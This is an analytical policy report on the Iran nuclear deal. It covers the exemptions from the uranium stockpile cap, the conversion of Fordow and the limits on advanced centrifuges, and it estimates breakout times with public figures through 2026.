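The Joint Commission made exceptions for waste and laboratory material on 6 January 2016, ten days before Implementation Day. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l’Agence* (2017) reproduces that decision in French. A year later the Joint Commission (2017) made another exception, for hold-up in the powder plant. The table gives the terms of both decisions, along with Albright and Stricker's estimates for the waste and laboratory residue and Iran's estimate for the powder plant.

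| Material | Decision | Main condition | Uranium involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid waste contaminated with low-enriched uranium | January 2016 | No facility for recovering the uranium for 15 years | 50–100 kg for all waste |
| Liquid waste and sludge, up to 3.67% | January 2016 | Same; Iran may solidify it without separating the uranium | Included above |
| Laboratory contamination at nearly 20% | January 2016 | Only in facilities that had told the IAEA they handled such uranium | Under 0.5 kg |
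| Residue in equipment that had converted 20% UF6 to oxide | January 2016 | Flush with depleted uranium until at most 3.67% | No figure given |
| Laboratory standards, reference sources and inspection samples | January 2016 | Weight ceilings | Up to 6 kg at 5% and 1 kg at nearly 20% |
| Hold-up in the powder plant | January 2017 | Flush to the natural level; no recovery facility for 15 years | 99.9 kg |

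Only the laboratory standards and samples had a weight limit. The waste exceptions also covered equivalent waste Iran produced later, so the amount outside the cap could grow.

The powder plant was the largest single item, with about 228 kg of uranium still in its process lines in November 2015, out of 2,904 kg that Iran had fed in. US officials had told the Institute for Science and International Security that summer that they expected Iran to empty the plant completely. Iran spent the last months before Implementation Day cleaning it, but Albright estimated that 100 to 200 kg remained, or at least half the cap, and that the amount was probably nearer 100 kg.

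### The dispute over the exemptions

The January 2016 exemptions only became public on 1 September 2016, when Albright and Stricker (2016) disclosed them in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, along with exceptions for heavy water and for shielded "hot cells". They argued that nothing justified keeping such decisions secret when the deal itself was public, and that secrecy would help Iran weaken its limits step by step. They also quoted a senior official who said that some of Iran's facilities would not have complied by Implementation Day without the exemptions.

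The White House rejected the report. An official told The Jerusalem Post, in *White House slams report of secret Iran deal exemptions*, that Iran had "never" been over 300 kg and that the IAEA had verified all the required steps. The official also objected to the word "secret", because the Commission's role and meetings were public and the administration had briefed Congress. State Department spokesman John Kirby said the limits applied to "usable" low-enriched uranium, according to Albright and Stricker's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*.

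The two sides were partly talking about different totals. The White House's claim that Iran had stayed under 300 kg left out the uranium the Commission had exempted, while Albright and Stricker were asking about all the low-enriched uranium in the country. Even the White House's narrower claim was in some doubt. In July 2016, before the exception for the powder plant, Russia's envoy in Vienna told the news agency TASS that uranium found in pipes and other equipment "exceeds the allowed limit of 300 kilograms".

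Whether Iran would have exceeded the cap on Implementation Day is harder to settle. The powder plant held 100 to 200 kg of uranium and the waste perhaps 50 to 100 kg, for a total of 150 to 300 kg against a limit of 202.8 kg. Smaller amounts also remained in the equipment at Natanz and Fordow. These estimates make a breach plausible, but they don't prove it without the official's statement. The laboratory residue clearly needed an exception from the rules on 20 percent uranium, but it amounted to less than half a kilogram. By comparison, Iran had 54.8 kg of nearly 20 percent uranium in scrap and waste in November 2015, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taking Stock of Iran’s Near 20 Percent LEU*.

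Better figures were available by February 2017, when the IAEA counted 101.7 kg of uranium towards the cap, of which 53.6 kg was UF6 and most of the rest was oxide. Adding the 99.9 kg in the powder plant gives 201.6 kg, just 1.2 kg under the limit. The powder plant figure was Iran's estimate, revised at the IAEA's request, and an underestimate of little more than 1 percent would have put the total over the cap. If the waste had counted too, Iran would have had about 252 to 302 kg, between a quarter and a half more than the limit. Albright and Stricker were therefore right that, by then, Iran was under the cap only because of the exemptions.

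The waste estimate is rough. A former IAEA safeguards official told Albright and Stricker that the waste could contain well over 100 kg of uranium, mostly in sludge and in chemical traps at the enrichment plants. *Iran nuclear deal documents released by world powers*, an Associated Press report carried by Global News, also gives more than 100 kg, but as the amount of waste containing uranium. If that is the weight of the waste itself, the uranium in it would weigh less.

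### Testing "unrecoverable"

Most of the exemptions depended on whether uranium was considered "unrecoverable". In February 2016 the IAEA's count of Iran's stock included 20 to 40 kg from the powder plant that Iran had described as recoverable. Albright complained that neither Iran nor the IAEA had defined the term, and that the IAEA's report didn't mention the rest of the uranium in the plant's pipes. Iran had therefore helped decide how much of its own uranium counted.

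A government racing to build a bomb might extract uranium at almost any cost, even if a plant manager might reasonably write it off as more expensive to extract than to replace. One hundred kilograms of low-enriched uranium would save the government more than a month of enrichment at Natanz. Albright and Stricker argued that separating the uranium from the other chemicals in such products is typically straightforward.

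Recovery would not have to be quick, either. In a breakout lasting most of a year, Iran could begin with its declared stock and natural uranium while chemists worked on the waste. Even a recovery process that took six months could help, because the recovered uranium would only have to be ready, as UF6, in time for the later months of enrichment.

If Iran had its full permitted stock and also recovered all the uranium in the waste and the powder plant, 150 to 200 kg in total, its breakout time would fall from 11.4 months to between 9.2 and 9.7. If flushing had made the uranium in the powder plant useless, recovering only what was in the waste would cut it to between 10.3 and 10.8 months. A loss of up to about two months is worth counting, though some defenders of the deal had dismissed the exempted amounts as too small to affect breakout. Iran could have cut the breakout time by twice as much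 by reinstalling its stored centrifuges.

The January 2017 decision used a better test than the one for waste, because inspectors could measure the result without judging how much effort Iran might one day put into recovering the uranium. Iran had to feed depleted uranium through the conversion line and the scrap system until what came out of each was no more enriched than natural uranium. It also had to dilute any enriched uranium that came out along the way. The material would not count toward the stockpile limit during this work, for up to 120 days. Iran started on 31 January 2017, so the period ended on 31 May.

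The test measures only the uranium that leaves the pipes, so it misses any that stays behind. In *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran’s Hold Up Material*, Albright asked why the Commission had banned a recovery plant if the mixing worked. He suspected that the powder might contain lumps of enriched uranium that Iran could pick out. Properly diluted uranium needs no such ban, because no chemical process can separate it back into enriched and depleted parts.

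The ban was still useful for early warning. A government that had decided to break out would ignore it, but if Iran built a recovery line beforehand, inspectors could report the violation before Iran used the line. The ban would give less warning of a line that Iran could assemble quickly during the breakout.

Because the uranium in the powder plant was worth so little commercially, Albright had also taken Iran's failure to export it as a sign that Iran still valued it. That doesn't follow, because to export the uranium without the equipment, Iran would first have had to get it out of the pipes, which was the difficulty all along.

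A stricter definition would specify who might recover the uranium and how long they would have. For example, it could count any uranium that a government could turn into UF6 within a year, whatever the expense, using equipment it had or could build in that time. Much of the waste would probably have counted under that definition, and the parties would have needed to raise the cap or remove the waste.

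### Publishing the exceptions

Bauer and Clawson note that the deal kept the Joint Commission's work confidential unless the Commission decided otherwise. Most of the Commission's decisions also required consensus under the deal's annex on the Commission. Any party could therefore have refused to approve an exception unless the others agreed to publish it, and Bauer and Clawson urged the United States to do so.

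The parties released eight documents on 23 December 2016, almost a year after adopting most of them. The EU's covering letter described them as "merely providing clarifications", as quoted in VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities*. It gave no reason for the timing. Two officials told the Associated Press that the release was meant to show unity, while the incoming Trump administration was threatening to leave the deal. Iran's Foreign Ministry put seven documents on its own website the same day, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016).

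The IAEA published the next decision, on the powder plant, much faster. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016) records that the Commission adopted it on 10 January 2017 and that the IAEA published it two days later. In February the IAEA also began to break down Iran's stock by chemical form, which made it possible to check the total against the cap. Other decisions stayed confidential.

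Publishing the exemptions did little visible harm to the deal. Iran's government helped to publish them, and Iran did not walk away, although some experts had argued that it might if they became public. The delay in publishing them had made small exemptions look like large concessions. Bauer and Clawson accepted that one could defend the exemptions as minor, but thought that hiding them made them look suspicious.

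The shortage of room under the cap was also foreseeable. Iran's plants had made about 16 tonnes of low-enriched UF6, so waste equal to 1 percent of production would take up more than half of a 300 kg limit. Drafters who want to cut a large stock to a small one should have inspectors measure the waste and hold-up before they set the cap. They can then count this material under the cap or give it a separate limit by weight. A separate limit of 50 kg of uranium, for instance, would have shortened breakout time by at most 17 days.

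The draft should also list solid waste, liquid waste, sludge, scrap, samples and hold-up, and state how inspectors will measure each. Anything not on the list should count in full until the parties agree otherwise. That would give the country holding the material a reason to report a problem early rather than ten days before the deadline.

The parties should publish each exception on the day they adopt it, along with the amount of material and the technical reason. The January 2017 decision met only part of this standard. It described the flushing procedure in detail but omitted the amount of uranium in the pipes, which the IAEA supplied six weeks later.

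## Restricting enrichment to one site: the conversion of Fordow

The other caps gave governments a year's warning of a breakout, but this was useful only if they could act on it, and their last resort was to bomb the plant. *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists* (Khlopkov, 2025) describes Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, as a heavily fortified facility 80 metres below ground, surrounded by anti-aircraft batteries. A breakout there would have been harder to stop by force than one at Natanz, so a year's warning would have been less useful.

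The deal therefore limited where Iran could use centrifuges as well as how many it could run. Annex I set these rules for 15 years:

| Activity | Permitted place |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium, and research on enrichment | Natanz |
| Testing centrifuges with uranium | The pilot plant at Natanz |
| Testing centrifuges mechanically, without uranium | The pilot plant and the Tehran Research Centre |
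| Separating stable isotopes with centrifuges | Fordow |

Iran could not install centrifuges anywhere else for any purpose. A centrifuge hall at an unlisted site would by itself violate the deal, so inspectors who found one would not have to find uranium in it or prove what Iran meant to do there. A list of declared sites for AI clusters could work the same way.

### Disclosure and deadlock

Iran built Fordow in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base near the city of Qom. According to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, Iran acknowledged the plant in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009, and the American, French and British leaders announced its existence on 25 September. Iran said construction had begun in 2007, while the United States said it had begun in 2006. The three leaders and the head of the IAEA said Iran had broken the detailed rules attached to its inspection agreement.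 Iran replied that it had stopped applying those rules in March 2007, but the IAEA never accepted that Iran could do so on its own. This dispute could not have arisen under the nuclear deal, which listed the permitted sites and so made a second secret plant a violation whatever the rules on declaring it.

Iran said it had built Fordow underground because the United States or Israel might attack. American analysts suspected that Iran meant to make weapon-grade uranium there in secret, partly because of the plant's size. It had room for 2,976 IR-1 centrifuges in 16 cascades. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have needed more than thirty years to enrich one year's fuel for the Bushehr reactor. But if Iran had supplied them with 1,020 kg of uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent, they could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about four months.

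Fordow began enriching uranium to 20 percent in December 2011. By October 2015 the plant had produced 245.9 kg of UF6 enriched up to that level, according to Khlopkov. This was more than enough for one bomb if enriched further.

During the negotiations, Western governments insisted that Iran stop all enrichment at Fordow. They also refused to let Iran keep the plant as a research site for advanced centrifuges. Iran had invested heavily in Fordow and was reluctant to lose it completely. Khlopkov saw a distinct possibility that this dispute alone would block the deal.

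The solution came from a Russian plant at Zelenogorsk in Siberia, which has enriched uranium with centrifuges since 1964 and produced stable isotopes since 1971. Centrifuges can separate stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of an element, if the operator can feed them in as a gas. In March 2015 officials told the Associated Press that any centrifuges left at Fordow would process elements such as zinc, xenon or germanium. They said there would be too few machines to make enough uranium for a weapon within a year.

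Iran could then keep centrifuges at Fordow without using them on uranium. In remarks quoted by The Tower, Albright objected that the plan "keeps the infrastructure in place" and would give Iran a head start if it wanted to enrich uranium there again.

### What Iran removed and what it kept

Fordow had 2,710 IR-1s in 16 cascades in May 2015, according to NTI. Under the deal, Iran could keep 1,044 of them, in six cascades in one of the plant's two wings. The table shows what Annex I required for each group of cascades and what Iran would have to do to use them for uranium again.

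| Cascades | Required change | Work needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in the other wing | Remove the centrifuges, pipework, feed and withdrawal stations, cabling, controls, vacuum pumps and mounting blocks | Refit the whole wing with equipment from monitored storage at Natanz |
| Two in the remaining wing | Remove the centrifuges, pipework, cabling, controls and vacuum pumps | Bring the equipment back from Natanz and reinstall it |
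| Two for stable isotopes (348 machines) | Disconnect them from the uranium feed line, store most of their pipework at Fordow and fit a new layout with Russian help | Refit the pipework stored on site |
| Two to stand idle | Stop them and remove the pipes linking them to other cascades | Restart them and connect a cylinder of UF6 |
| Two to keep spinning without uranium | Remove the linking pipes, and stop the machines once the isotope conversion was complete | Connect a cylinder of UF6 |

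Iran had used the linking pipes to run cascades in tandem and enrich uranium to 20 percent. Removing them made a return to that level much harder, but not impossible, as the think tank JINSA said of a similar rule. Iran could refit the pipes, or collect the product of a cascade and feed it through again.

Annex I required Iran to disable one IR-1 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant more permanently than those at Fordow, by removing its rotors and injecting epoxy resin into its pipes. At Fordow, four cascades kept nearly all their uranium pipework. Their 696 machines could serve as spares for the isotope cascades, but that was two spares for every machine in use, and spares do not need to be connected to anything. The annex also did not require any change to the tunnels and halls.

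The remaining machines added modestly to Iran's capacity. If Iran had put all 1,044 back to work on uranium on the first day of a breakout, the baseline time would have fallen from 11.4 months to 9.4. With only the four cascades that still had their pipework, it would have fallen to 10 months. The 1,044 machines alone, starting with the permitted stock, would have needed more than four and a half years to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. This supports what the officials had said in March 2015, but only because of the stockpile cap. With 1,020 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, the Fordow machines alone would have needed 11.4 months.

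The deal allowed IAEA inspectors to visit Fordow daily, on request, for 15 years. They would also measure the uranium left over from earlier enrichment to help them distinguish old traces from new ones.

### The isotope project and the return of uranium

Russian and Iranian officials were still negotiating the conversion in May 2016, according to Tasnim's *Rosatom*. The Russian state fuel company TVEL began modifying the cascades in 2017 to produce two isotopes but had not finished by November 2019.

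Annex I allowed two cascades to keep spinning until their conversion to isotope production was complete, but it set no deadline for the conversion. The cascades were still spinning almost four years after Implementation Day, and the delay made uranium enrichment easier to resume.

On 5 November 2019, Iran asked for inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. On 6 November, the inspectors verified that a cylinder of natural UF6 had arrived from Natanz and been connected to the two spinning cascades, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). Tasnim's *Iran Restarts Uranium Enrichment at Fordow* says Iran started feeding in gas at midnight and calls this the start of enrichment. But the IAEA described the planned feeding as passivation, a preparatory step. Enrichment began on 9 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*.

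The two cascades added only 7 percent to the capacity permitted at Natanz, which would have shortened a breakout by less than a month. The cylinder held 2,000 kg of UF6, enough to feed the cascades for more than two years. This step, Iran's fourth breach, gained it little uranium but ended the ban on using the underground site.

Iran's return to enrichment at Fordow also stopped the isotope project. *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* (World Nuclear News) reports that TVEL suspended its work in December 2019 because Iran had fed UF6 into cascades in the same room as those being converted for isotope production. In a statement carried by Daily Sabah (2019), TVEL said that the project could continue only if Iran dismantled the centrifuges used for uranium and decontaminated the room. A working isotope plant would therefore have given Iran a reason not to bring uranium back, but no such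 plant was working in 2019.

American sanctions might have stopped the project anyway. After enrichment resumed, the United States said it would end the sanctions waiver for Fordow on 15 December, according to Arab News' *Russia suspends revamp work at Iran’s Fordow nuclear plant*. Crisis Group reports that a senior Russian diplomat insisted Russia had halted the work but not abandoned it, and that Iran's atomic energy organization said it could continue alone. But by May 2025 Fordow was an enrichment plant again, with all six IR-1 cascades operating.

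### Enrichment to 60 percent and the strikes of 2025

Iran then installed better centrifuges at Fordow, and in 2022 it began enriching uranium to 20 percent there in a cascade of 166 IR-6s, according to ANS's *Iran’s use of advanced enrichment centrifuges raises concerns* (2022). It later enriched uranium there to 60 percent. Early in 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit found that Iran had made an undeclared change to the plant's set-up for making highly enriched uranium. The IAEA then reported finding uranium at Fordow enriched to 83.7 percent.

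By May 2025 Iran had again filled the 16 cascade places in Fordow's original design, with six IR-1 cascades and ten IR-6 cascades. Seven of the IR-6 cascades were operating. If each IR-6 cascade had 166 machines, and each machine produced 6 SWU a year (the low end of Holdren's range for Iran's newest model), the plant's working capacity was about 8,000 SWU a year, more than the deal had allowed at Natanz. Starting with 60 percent uranium, Fordow could have produced enough for one bomb in about five days, not counting time for any repiping. Fordow and Natanz had together produced 408.6 kg of 60 percent uranium, enough for about ten bombs.

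Israel bombed Fordow in June 2025. On 21 June, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 bombs on it, of a type built to reach deeply buried targets, the Massive Ordnance Penetrator. The strikes probably destroyed many of the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, according to ECFR's *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*. In October 2025, Israel National News' *IAEA* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the bombed sites "massively damaged" but said the uranium was largely unaffected and that some of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was still at Fordow.

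Inspectors have not returned to Fordow, and outsiders know little about what remains inside. Al Jazeera's *صور أقمار صناعية حديثة لمنشآت إيران النووية* (2026) describes satellite images from June 2026 that showed the tunnel entrances still blocked with earth but could not show the condition of the halls. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since the strikes.

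The 2025 strikes suggest that bombing could put Fordow out of action despite its depth, but they used aircraft and bombs that only the United States has. A year's warning of a breakout at Fordow was therefore more useful to the United States than to governments without those weapons. Inspectors had been able to account for the uranium inside, but even a successful strike left other governments unable to do so.

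### Conversion or closure

Albright's warning proved correct, because Iran restarted enrichment with centrifuges that the deal had left in place. If Iran had emptied the second wing too, it would have had to bring centrifuges back from Natanz while inspectors watched. Installing the first two cascades would have taken about a month at the rate Albright assumed for reinstallation, two cascades a month, whereas connecting the cylinder in 2019 took only a day.

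That extra month would have been useful in a breakout, but it would hardly have changed what happened at Fordow. The deal emptied ten of the 16 cascade positions, and Iran had refilled them all by 2025. As long as the halls were usable, removing equipment could only delay Iran's return.

Demanding full closure also risked ending with no deal. Iran would then have kept 2,710 centrifuges under the mountain and could have resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent. Under the conversion, Fordow had no uranium for almost four years, and inspectors were present when Iran brought it back. If Khlopkov is right that the dispute could have blocked the negotiations, conversion was the better choice.

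The parties could still have left less equipment at Fordow. Iran could have stored the four spare cascades at Natanz without losing any isotope production. The parties could also have set a date for stopping the two spinning cascades, so that Russia's slow progress would not extend their use. The isotope project also needed protection from sanctions if it was to give Iran a reason to keep uranium out of Fordow.

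One weakness of the rule confining enrichment to Natanz was that it set no boundary or maximum depth for the site. Iran is now building at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear facility next to Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. If the deal had lasted, Iran might have argued that a plant there was part of Natanz, at least after the ten-year rule keeping its centrifuges in their existing units expired.

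Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A site limit should therefore give coordinates for each permitted site, and a maximum depth if the aim is to keep sites within reach of military action.

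## Limiting the testing and manufacture of better centrifuges

Iran could have kept to every limit on its existing centrifuges and still cut its breakout time sharply if it had a better model ready to install. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that an IR-6 would do about 6.5 SWU a year in a production cascade. Replacing the 5,060 permitted IR-1s with as many IR-6s would have cut the baseline breakout time from 11.4 months to less than two. The deal therefore limited how Iran could test and build new models, as well as which models it could use for production.

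### What Iran could test

Iran could build or test only the centrifuge models named in Annex I. For ten years, Iran could test four of the advanced models with uranium. The table combines the public rules with the group sizes in Iran's confidential long-term enrichment plan.

| Model | Permitted tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine, and a cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One machine |
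| IR-6 | Single machines, then roughly 10 together, then roughly 20; up to 30 from July 2024 |
| IR-8 | One machine, then 3, roughly 10 and roughly 20; up to 30 from July 2024 |
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | None |

Iran could also spin as many as two single machines of each of these models without uranium. It agreed not to research other ways of enriching uranium, such as lasers, for ten years.

Testing centrifuges in small groups limited what Iran could learn. A production cascade had about 164 machines, and the Institute reported that the IR-2m and IR-4 did less work per machine in full cascades than alone or in small groups. Good results from ten machines would therefore have left Iran unsure how a full cascade would perform. Iran had already run a 164-machine cascade of each model in the pilot plant at Natanz. Annex I required it to remove both cascades and store the machines.

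Centrifuges enrich uranium even while they are being tested. For ten years, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams from its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, which turned them back into natural uranium. The pipes had to be welded, leaving no point where Iran could draw off the enriched product. Iran could measure the enrichment before the streams mixed, so it learned how well the machines worked without adding to its stockpile.

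Iran could still model new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. But to turn a design into a prototype for mechanical testing within the ten years, it had to present the project to the Joint Commission and get its approval. The restriction began when a design became an object that inspectors could count. Annex I did ban computer simulations of nuclear explosives, but a similar ban on centrifuge modelling would probably have been hard to check.

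### The dispute over "roughly 10"

The long-term plan let Iran test "roughly 10" IR-6s together before moving to roughly 20. By 2017 Iran had exceeded ten. Blanc and Acton (2017), in *The Trump Administration and the Iran Nuclear Deal*, cite reports of up to 13 machines, while Albright (2017), in *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits*, gives 13 to 15.

The other parties disagreed about what "roughly" allowed. Some proposed a limit of 11, while others thought the word might permit 13. According to Blanc and Acton, the United States, Britain, France and Germany reportedly settled on 11, and Iran kept to that number without accepting their interpretation. Albright says the United States and its European allies insisted on 10.

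The extra machines made little practical difference. Three IR-6s would do about 20 SWU a year, or 0.4 percent of the capacity permitted at Natanz, and the welded pipes would have remixed their output. Blanc and Acton concluded that briefly running 13 would not meaningfully speed up Iran's research.

Albright was more concerned about spare parts. By August 2017 Iran had built eight IR-8 rotor assemblies, although it could then run only one IR-8 with uranium. He also doubted that Iran's later compliance was deliberate. The bellows, which are flexible joints between the rotor tubes, kept failing, and all but one of the IR-8s and many of the IR-6s had broken. Iran could have used the breakages to justify building many more.

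Albright's complaint concerned a larger gap than the dispute over 10 or 11 machines. Annex I capped newly replenished IR-1 spares at 500, but neither the annex nor the plan gave a number for IR-6 or IR-8 spares. A limit of 11 operating machines and two spare rotor assemblies, for example, would have settled both questions.

Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, warned that a newer agreement buried disagreements in imprecise language and risked failing as earlier ones had. The same problem may arise again. In October 2026 US Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, and Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, noted that it was unclear what he meant.

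### Building centrifuges without rotors

From the end of year 8, in January 2024, Iran could manufacture up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors. The rotor is the tube that spins inside the casing, and a centrifuge can't enrich uranium without it. Iran had to store these incomplete machines at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. After year 10 it could make complete machines at the same rate.

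This let Iran prepare its factories before it could expand its enrichment plant. It also let Iran build up a reserve, which by January 2026 could have reached 400 IR-6s and 400 IR-8s without rotors. The Institute estimated that each IR-6 could provide 6.5 SWU a year and each IR-8 could provide 13. Once fitted with rotors, all these machines together would have provided 7,800 SWU a year, about one and a half times the capacity of the permitted IR-1s. The IR-8 figure is uncertain because the Institute derived it from the model's theoretical output.

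The rotors were therefore the most important parts to monitor. For 20 years, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number every tube and bellows. Iran also had to declare the equipment used to make rotors, including the machines that shape metal tubes or wind carbon fibre, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously.

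This system did not cover other centrifuge parts, which added to the concern that Iran was making more of them than it needed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Sixth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* also lists questions about whether Iran had made rotor tubes and bellows on undeclared equipment, which inspectors would not have been monitoring.

The deal also required Iran to use a procurement channel for nuclear-related imports, some of which needed approval from a working group. The channel was due to close when the Security Council resolution lapsed in October 2025, and the Institute suggested extending both the channel and the resolution for another ten years.

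Import controls were also becoming less effective. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed critical centrifuge goods that Iran couldn't make. Voûte and Lincy judged in 2021 that Iran's industry had improved enough that difficulty getting these goods probably no longer held it back.

### The schedule after year 10

The long-term plan set out how Iran would move from testing to production. The table gives dates counted strictly from Implementation Day. The last column shows the result of the baseline breakout calculation at the end of each period, assuming capacity grows evenly to the 12,500 SWU set by the plan's conversion rule.

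| Period | Ends | Main change | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–8 | January 2024 | Small tests of advanced models | 11.4 |
| Years 9–10 | January 2026 | Manufacture of IR-6s and IR-8s without rotors | 11.4 |
| Year 11 | January 2027 | IR-2ms or IR-4s begin to replace IR-1s | 7.6 |
| Year 12 | January 2028 | Tests of one full cascade each of up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s | 5.7 |
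| Year 13 | January 2029 | 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s in place | 4.6 |
| Years 14–15 | January 2031 | No limit on the number of IR-2ms and IR-4s | Depends on how many Iran builds |

The Institute estimated four months for the end of year 13, because it also counted the full IR-6 and IR-8 cascades. It divided the official 12 months by three because capacity would grow roughly threefold. In August 2015, before it had these details, the Institute had estimated six months based on talks with American and European officials.

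Some of the deal's supporters overstated what it provided. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* credited the limits with keeping breakout time at 12 months or more for over a decade. US Energy Secretary Moniz told the Associated Press that the administration had promised a breakout time of at least one year for ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* (2016). He also confirmed that Iran could install any number of advanced centrifuges after year 13.

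Iran intended to build up quickly to 100,000 SWU a year, according to the Institute. At that capacity, a breakout would take about 18 days, even with the stockpile cap still in force. President Obama told NPR in April 2015 that breakout times in years 13 to 15 could shrink "almost down to zero". But Iran would have needed about 27,000 IR-2ms to reach that capacity, so the shorter breakout time depended on a large manufacturing effort as well as on the limits expiring.

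Iran might also have moved faster than the schedule. The text describes the plan as a voluntary commitment, and the Institute was unsure what the other parties could do if Iran changed it after year 10. Annex I required the IAEA to confirm every year that Iran's activities matched the plan, so governments would probably have known about a change. But by then the special procedure for restoring UN sanctions would have lapsed with the Security Council resolution.

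### The case for limits that expire

Obama said the deal would give the United States 13 to 15 years of assurance that breakout would take at least a year, according to KCUR (2015), a public radio station. This was longer than the ten years Moniz claimed. Republicans including House Speaker John Boehner cited Obama's remark about the later years as a sign of the deal's weakness.

In August 2015 Obama answered that it was hardly a bad deal if breakout time grew for 15 years and then returned to its existing level. According to TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), he argued that without a deal Iran would be installing more and more advanced centrifuges anyway. The State Department added that Iran's commitment never to seek a nuclear weapon and the ability to monitor its programme would outlast the limits.

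The baseline equations largely support Obama's comparison if Iran had stopped expanding its enrichment capacity at the end of year 13. Once the stockpile cap ended in January 2031, Iran could have held the 1,020 kg of low-enriched uranium needed for one bomb. A plant of 12,500 SWU could then have finished the enrichment in 29 days, compared with about five weeks before the deal. A plant of 100,000 SWU would have taken less than four days, so the situation after the limits ended could also have been far worse than before the deal.

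There is good evidence that the limits slowed Iran in the meantime. Albright's institute described a three-year lull in the deployment of advanced centrifuges, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. Voûte and Lincy's account of the IR-6 suggests how much the testing rules had held back Iran's work. Under the long-term plan, Iran would not have tested a full IR-6 cascade until July 2027. Instead, it began testing a 72-machine cascade in early 2020, had 135 machines in it by June, and was using the model to enrich uranium to 60 percent in 2021.

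Expiry dates also gave Iran a reason to accept tight limits. The deal kept the interim accord's promise to eventually treat Iran like any other state without nuclear weapons. Permanent limits would have contradicted that promise, and Iran would probably have demanded higher limits in return.

A drawback of fixed expiry dates is that a country can wait for them to pass without giving anyone more reason to trust it. Levite warned in 2021 that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legitimately move closer to a bomb. The parties could have tied expiry to evidence as well as time, as they did for some of the remaining EU sanctions. These were to end eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever came first. A limit on centrifuges could instead end at the later of two such events. Iran might reasonably have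 objected that this could keep the limit in place indefinitely, so such a limit would need a final date or an independent way to settle disputes over the evidence.

### Why the 2015 limits would no longer give a year

Iran's engineers would keep what they had learned even if Iran accepted the old limits again, just as AI developers would keep a more efficient algorithm under a cap on compute. Levite argued in 2021 that this knowledge, together with Iran's equipment and industry, would keep breakout time well below a year. According to a May 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Iran's best centrifuges in June 2025 were roughly six times as efficient as those it had in 2015. Iran had also learned to install them faster.

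*Coming Up Short*, a post that accompanied the article, recalculates breakout time with these improvements. It starts from about the 2015 limits, with 5,000 SWU of capacity and 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent. Iran installs six cascades a month, the rate the IAEA observed in 2025, instead of two. Each cascade has about 170 machines that each do 6 SWU a year, so Iran adds 6,120 SWU of annual capacity every month, more than the whole permitted plant at Natanz.

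If new machines again start work the month after installation, then by the post's figures the stock of low-enriched uranium would grow from 300 kg to about 390 kg after one month, 590 kg after two and 890 kg after three. It would pass the necessary 1,000 kg early in the fourth month. Enriching this to 90 percent would take about two weeks, but the post's estimate includes up to two months to install and use suitable cascades, for a total of four to five months.

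The post then considers the "zero-zero" proposal that American and Iranian negotiators were discussing, under which Iran would start with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. Breakout would take six to seven months, still well short of the 2015 target.

The next table repeats the calculation with the correct starting stock of 203 kg of uranium for the 2015 limits. It leaves out time for rearranging cascades, so some results are shorter than the post's. It also separates the effect of better machines from that of faster installation.

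| Starting point | Cascades added each month | SWU per machine added | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits | 2 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 2015 limits | 6 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 2015 limits | 2 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 2015 limits | 6 | 6 | 4.0 |
| No centrifuges or stock | 6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| No centrifuges or stock | 2 | 6 | 8.7 |
| No centrifuges or stock | 1 | 6 | 12.1 |

Better centrifuges have shortened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, more than faster installation has. Removing every installed centrifuge and all the enriched uranium would make breakout time only 1.3 months longer than under the 2015 limits, because Iran could replace the lost capacity so quickly.

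These results assume that Iran has enough good centrifuges on hand, an important caveat noted in the post. A breakout in 4.0 months would require about 3,000 new machines, and one in 5.3 months about 5,000. Iran may have kept up its 2025 installation rate partly by using stockpiled machines. Attacks have since damaged its factories, and IAEA monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021, so outsiders don't know how many machines Iran has or can make.

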